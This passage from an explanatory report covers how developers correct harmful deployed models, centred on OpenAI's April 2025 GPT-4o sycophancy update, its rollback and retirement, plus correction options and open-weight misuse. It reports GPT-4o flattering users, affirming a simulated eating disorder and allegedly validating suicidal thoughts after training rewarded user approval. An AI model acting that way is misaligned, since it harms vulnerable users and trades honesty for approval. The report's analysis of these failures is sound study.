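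Anthropic could run this search because it had kept the transcripts. Some businesses pay for a service that doesn't keep their data, which makes such searches much harder. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that a tool in public beta since November 2026 lets these customers find misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud storage.

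As with filters, how much monitoring a small model needs depends on the harm. Failing to detect a suicidal user may be even more serious with a small model than with a large one, if the small model gives worse replies.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter people

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, though stronger models such as o1 had been available for months. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please.

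OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In one test, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that this behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's own rules for its models, which include a section on avoiding sycophancy.

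The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores the model's replies on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had limited sycophancy.

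For example, suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main measure and 5 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main measure counts for 80% of the total and user approval for 20%, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

Before launch, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the launch process had no test for it. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

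The trial with users was unlikely to reveal this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used to train the update. A model that had learned to win approval would get good ratings whether or not its replies were good for people. Like the patients in Nairobi and the pupils in Turkey, users could be satisfied with something that didn't help them.

### Rolling it back

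OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Some users therefore had the new version for four or five days.

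OpenAI then announced several changes to its testing:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now stop a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and the measured results look good.
- The launch process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even minor updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected the effects to be subtle.

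Simon Willison found OpenAI's first statement thin, but he compared the longer account to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). The longer account is unusually open about a decision that went wrong. Still, the first change will be hard to apply, because testers often have vague doubts about a new model, and OpenAI can't hold back every update that somebody dislikes.

### Retiring GPT-4o

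OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers objected so strongly that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. Rolling back the April update had not fully removed this trait, which some users valued.

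On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. OpenAI (2026) said newer models had better personalities and let users choose how warm or enthusiastic replies should be. It also said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That small share could still be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025. The figure also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

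Many users were angry. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some made their own replacements. OpenAI had left GPT-4o available through the API, so anyone who could set up a simple app could keep talking to it. Such an app wouldn't have ChatGPT's parental controls or its system prompt. Withdrawing a model from one product can therefore leave the users most attached to it with less protection.

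OpenAI used feedback from GPT-4o's users to shape GPT-5.1, one of its replacements, but removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversations. OpenAI denied that it caused his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In November, plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits blamed GPT-4o for suicides and delusions, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model too quickly despite internal warnings about sycophancy.

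Raine died about two weeks before the April update, so rolling back that update could not have fixed whatever happened in his case. The rollback dealt with a sudden change that millions of people noticed. If the model had been causing rarer harm all along, the previous version would have had the same fault.

### Choosing a correction

Developers have several ways to respond when they discover that a hosted model is doing harm.

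| Correction | Usual speed | Main side effects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Doesn't protect API customers, may worsen other replies | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| Restrict a feature | Days, or weeks with notice | Harmless uses stop too | Grok's image editing, Character.AI's chats for minors |
| Roll back | About a day | Loses the update's improvements, brings back old faults | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
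| Retrain | Weeks or months | May cause new faults | GPT-5's replies to users in distress |
| Withdraw | Hours in an emergency, weeks with notice | Breaks products, upsets attached users | Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, GPT-4o in 2026 |

Suppose an updated model gives harmful replies to 1,000 people a day, the previous version gave them to 200 a day, and retraining takes 30 days. If the developer only retrains, 30,000 people get a harmful reply in the meantime. Adding a system prompt that immediately halves the daily number reduces this to 15,000. Rolling back after one day reduces it to 6,800 (1,000 on the first day and 200 on each of the other 29). Withdrawing the model immediately avoids all of these replies, but everyone it would have helped has to do without it.

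Quick corrections and retraining work well together. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within hours of recognising the problem, which gave the company time to roll the model back carefully. A developer that changes only the system prompt leaves API customers to deal with the fault themselves.

Rolling back a model works only if an earlier version was better. When the harm comes from a new feature, such as realistic editing of strangers' photos, restricting that feature is usually the better choice. If only a few accounts are causing the harm, the developer can ban them without affecting other users.

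Developers also have to correct safeguards that block too much, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. This is usually less urgent, but delay can still harm people. A patient who can't get a blood test explained may worry for days or ignore a result that needs attention.

A business that uses someone else's model can also prepare by keeping a second model ready, testing it on the same tasks and deciding in advance what would make it switch. If its provider offers fixed versions, the business can use one to avoid sudden changes like the April update. But it then has to find out about faults and move to a corrected version itself.

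### Why older models stay in service

OpenAI lets business and education customers use some older models for a limited time after a new release. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, these customers need to adapt existing workflows, update custom chatbots and finish ongoing projects. Even if a newer model is better on average, it may break a program that expects answers in a particular format. A hospital may also have to approve the new version before using it.

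However, a developer that keeps an old model available must go on running and monitoring it, and its faults continue to affect users. For example, GPT-4o replied worse than GPT-5 to people in distress, and the bird flu researcher fell back on older Claude models. OpenAI says that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use.

A developer can compromise by removing an old model from its general chatbot while keeping it for businesses that have tested it on a narrow task. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-4o. This works best if the developer also checks what API customers use the model for, because a companion app can use the same API as an invoice reader.

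### Correcting an open-weight model

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't roll back or withdraw their copies, but it can publish a better version. Many people would probably switch, since traffic on commercial platforms moves to new models within weeks. A clinic might welcome a version that handles questions about self-harm better, but someone who wants the old version because it helps with fraud can keep it indefinitely.

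Companies that host open-weight models can filter requests, monitor accounts and stop offering a faulty version. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 prompts that tested for cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a reply that broke the test's rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time. A host that adds no protection of its own will pass many of those replies on to its customers.

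Hosts could agree to share warnings about abusive customers, and a platform such as Hugging Face could refuse to distribute versions altered for abuse. Neither measure would stop someone who already has a copy, but both would make abuse harder for people who lack the hardware or skill to run the model themselves.

Other defences work whichever model an abuser uses. Employers can require a second login check, software companies can fix flaws before attackers find them, social networks can remove fake accounts and sexual images made without consent, and prosecutors can charge the people who run "nudify" sites. The developer can help by telling these defenders what it has learned about its model, but they bear most of the burden. A bank that holds large payments to new recipients for a day gives scam victims time to reconsider, but it also delays legitimate purchases, such as a car.
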